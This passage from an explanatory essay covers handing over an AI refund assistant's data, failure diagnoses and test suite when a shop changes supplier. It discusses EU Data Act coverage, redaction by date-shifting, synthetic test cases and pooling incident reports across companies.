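It is less clear whether the Act covers the assistant at all. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026), which isn't binding, says the Act's definition follows common definitions of cloud computing, including software sold as a service. Gauci compares some AI products to a music streaming service, which the Commission places outside the Act because the customer pays for music rather than configurable computing. A shop that only receives finished drafts looks similar to the streaming customer. A shop that can configure the policy search, choose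 the model and manage its own workspace has a better case for coverage.

The Act exempts custom-built services from some duties, but they still have to export data. This supplier sells much the same assistant to 40 retailers, so it probably couldn't claim those exemptions. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a draft amendment that would exempt small and medium-sized providers from most switching duties under contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. Freshfields, a law firm, expects agreement on the package in the first half of 2027.

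### Whether the export includes diagnoses and graders

Whether the shop could demand the coat diagnosis is unsettled, and the Commission's explanation of exportable data mentions neither diagnoses nor graders.

The shop can argue that a diagnosis is metadata, which the Act defines as a structured description of data or its use that makes the data easier to find or use. The supplier's note that the coat draft followed an expired policy arguably fits this definition, and it exists only because the shop used the assistant. The supplier can reply that its developer wrote the note, and that the note describes the internal functioning of its service because it explains how the search selects documents.

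Splitting the diagnosis between the shop and the supplier would mostly satisfy both claims. The shop would get the finding that the draft promised $120 under a policy that expired on 31 January, since this is about the shop's own data and the shop needs it to test a successor. The supplier would keep the finding that the ranking code doesn't read the expiry field, which is about its own software and would be of little use to a successor with a different search.

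Graders less clearly count as exportable data, because they are neither inputs to the assistant nor its outputs. They might instead be *digital assets*, a category that includes applications. A customer can take these if its right to use them doesn't depend on the contract it is leaving. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, describes digital assets as essentially content and intellectual property that the customer uploaded. On that reading, the shop could take a grading prompt it wrote, but not one the supplier wrote unless their ownership terms gave the shop a separate right to use it.

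The testing-tool vendor is more likely to be covered, because it sells software as a service. But its customer is the supplier, so the supplier, not the shop, has the right to export the tests.

Law firms already advise providers on these lists. *EU Data Act Cloud and Edge Computing Services*, a contract checklist, recommends naming the exportable and non-exportable data while protecting innovation derived from customers' use of the service. A supplier could easily treat diagnoses as protected innovation. The shop should therefore get diagnoses and its own graders listed as exportable when it signs the contract, rather than rely on winning an argument about metadata later.

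### The refund deployment, item by item

Suppose the shop changes supplier on the dates above, under the mixed ownership terms suggested earlier.

| Item | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The year's 120,000 emails and drafts | The supplier returns them and deletes its copies; the shop keeps only what it needs for accounts, disputes and testing | Most will never become tests |
| Kettle case | Redact and hand over | The shopper's name and address don't affect the answer |
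| Original coat record | The shop keeps it while a dispute is possible, then deletes it; the supplier deletes its copy | An auditor may need the real record |
| Coat test | Rewrite as a synthetic case and hand over | The dates matter, but could identify the shopper |
| Coat diagnosis | Hand over; the supplier keeps the lesson about its search | The successor needs to know which conditions caused the failure |
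| The 24 coat variants | Hand over, after checking for real details; the supplier keeps altered copies | They also test software that other retailers use |
| Reviewers' names and individual error rates | Remove the names; keep the combined rates | The successor needs the miss rate, not a list of who missed what |
| Graders for the shop's rules | Hand over with the answers used to check them | The successor can then confirm that they still work |
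| The supplier's general test code | The supplier keeps it and exports the cases in a common format | The code belongs to the supplier |
| Release set | The shop keeps it | The successor's developers shouldn't see the cases |
| An email that a shopper has validly asked the shop to erase | Delete every copy, including any test | A redacted copy may still identify the shopper |
| Records relevant to a lawsuit | Keep them unchanged, in separate storage | They may be evidence |

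The shop should export the records, check that the export is complete, and rewrite the cases that need it, and only then tell the supplier to delete its copies. At 20 minutes a case, rewriting 240 cases would take one developer 80 hours, or two weeks. That fits within the retrieval period, but the old assistant may no longer be running by then, so the developer should do the work earlier.

### What redaction costs

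The shop can remove the shopper's name from the kettle case without affecting the test, but the coat case is harder to redact. The shopper asked on 13 April for a refund on a coat delivered on 3 March. If the shop deletes both dates, nobody can tell that the request came 41 days after delivery, so the test no longer has a right answer.

A common compromise is to shift all of a person's dates by the same number of days. This preserves the 41 days between delivery and request but can still make the test wrong. If the shop moves the dates back by 90 days, the coat arrives on 3 December and the request comes on 13 January, while the holiday policy is still in force. Promising $120 is then correct, but the test would fail an assistant for doing so.

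The shop can move the policy's dates by 90 days too. The holiday policy would then expire on 2 November, before most people have started their holiday shopping. The test's logic would stay the same, but the odd date might make a model less likely to rely on the policy than on the real one.

Health records have the same problem on a larger scale. HIPAA allows two ways to remove identifying information. One is to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including every date directly related to the patient except the year. The other is to have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. In Unell and colleagues' example of a rejected answer, a physician had asked for a patient's cardiology visits in date order. If all the visits took place in one year, the first method would make that example useless. The expert method might allow shifted dates that keep the order.

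Even after a code replaces the shopper's name, the record is still personal data under the GDPR for anyone who can reasonably link it to the shopper. The shop could make that link by searching its orders for a $120 coat delivered on 3 March.

A synthetic case avoids these problems by starting from the diagnosis instead of the email. The developer lists the conditions that caused the failure, which here are a request between 30 and 60 days after delivery, an expired policy that allowed 60 days, and a search that can still find that policy. They invent a shopper and an order that meet those conditions, such as a $95 jacket delivered on 10 March and a request on 20 April.

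The developer should run the new case on the faulty assistant before relying on it. In the earlier example, the original coat case passed three runs out of 20 with the expired policy in the library. If the jacket case also passes about three, it probably preserves the fault. If it passes 12, the rewriting has removed something that contributed to the failure, such as an ambiguous phrase in the email, and the diagnosis may be incomplete. The developer can only make this comparison while both the original case and the faulty version are still available.

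Synthetic cases preserve only what the developer understood, so they leave out any undiagnosed second fault that the original email might contain. The shop should therefore keep a small number of originals for as long as it has a lawful reason to, particularly for failures whose cause is unconfirmed.

### What the successor needs to run the suite

To run the coat test, the successor needs the policy library as well as the email. The shop has probably removed the expired policy from its live library by now, so the test must include a copy of the library that still contains it. The test must also include the simulated order system, the date the request arrived, the grader and its settings, the number of trials and the required pass rate.

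Some tests won't transfer even with all of this. The old supplier's tests may check which documents the search returned, but the successor's assistant might read every policy each time instead of searching. Tests that check the draft or the refund form transfer more easily, because any refund assistant has to produce those.

Losing some of the tests makes total scores misleading. Suppose the old assistant passed 228 of 240 tests, or 95%, and the successor can run only 180 of them and passes 171, also 95%. If the old assistant passed 178 of those same 180, the successor did worse on them. The shop therefore needs the old assistant's result on each test, not just its total.

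The best way to check a handover is to try it while the old assistant is still running. Someone from the shop or the successor installs the suite on a computer with no access to the old supplier's internal test systems, runs it on the old assistant, and compares the results with the supplier's. They then put back a known fault, such as the search that ignores expiry dates, and check that the coat test fails. The supplier can send anything that is missing because it is still under contract.

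The shop should run the release set itself or ask an outsider to do it. It should also draw a new random sample once the successor's assistant is in use, because the 4% failure rate applies only to the old assistant.

### Pooling failures across organisations

Some failures are too rare for one shop to learn from. A mistake that occurs in one draft out of 500,000 would take 50 months on average to appear at a shop with 10,000 drafts a month. Across forty such shops, it would appear about every five weeks. If staff catch 60% of wrong drafts, it would take about seven years on average for someone at a single shop to notice the mistake, but about two months for someone at any of the forty. Pooling helps this much only if the shops' assistants share the fault and the shop that finds it tells the others.

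Incident databases are meant to provide this kind of warning. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects public reports of harm involving AI, many of them news stories. These reports can suggest what to test for, but a news story seldom includes the trace, the model version or the retrieved documents, so a developer usually can't reproduce the failure. Companies have better records but also have reasons not to share them.

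A pooled record could expose a shopper's private details to dozens of companies instead of one. Using synthetic cases removes most of this risk, as it does in a handover. The organisation running the database should still check each case, because the company submitting it may overlook an identifying detail. In US aviation, NASA similarly removes names from the reports that pilots and other staff send to its Aviation Safety Reporting System.

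A company that reports its own failure may give an injured customer evidence to use in court. US medical-device rules reduce this risk a little by stating that a report isn't necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. Aviation regulators go further and generally don't penalise unintentional violations reported to NASA within ten days. A voluntary AI database can't waive penalties, so companies would probably report minor failures more readily than serious ones unless a law protected them.

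Even mandatory reports don't give failure rates. The US Food and Drug Administration warns against using its public database of device reports to calculate them, because many events go unreported and the reports don't show how many people used each device. A pooled AI database would have the same problems unless each company also supplied its number of drafts and a failure rate from a random sample.

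A published test may leak into the training data of later models, as happened with SWE-bench. Dishonest shoppers could also learn from the test what fault it checks for, and exploit that fault at every shop that still has it.

Restricting access to trusted members slows both problems, but it excludes independent researchers and small shops that can't join. Another approach is to publish the conditions of the failure after the supplier has repaired it, and keep the tests private. For the coat, the entry would describe a search that returns an expired policy with a longer deadline than the current one. Each shop could then write a case from its own policies, with a different product and dates. A model that had memorised the entry would still have to work out the right refund.
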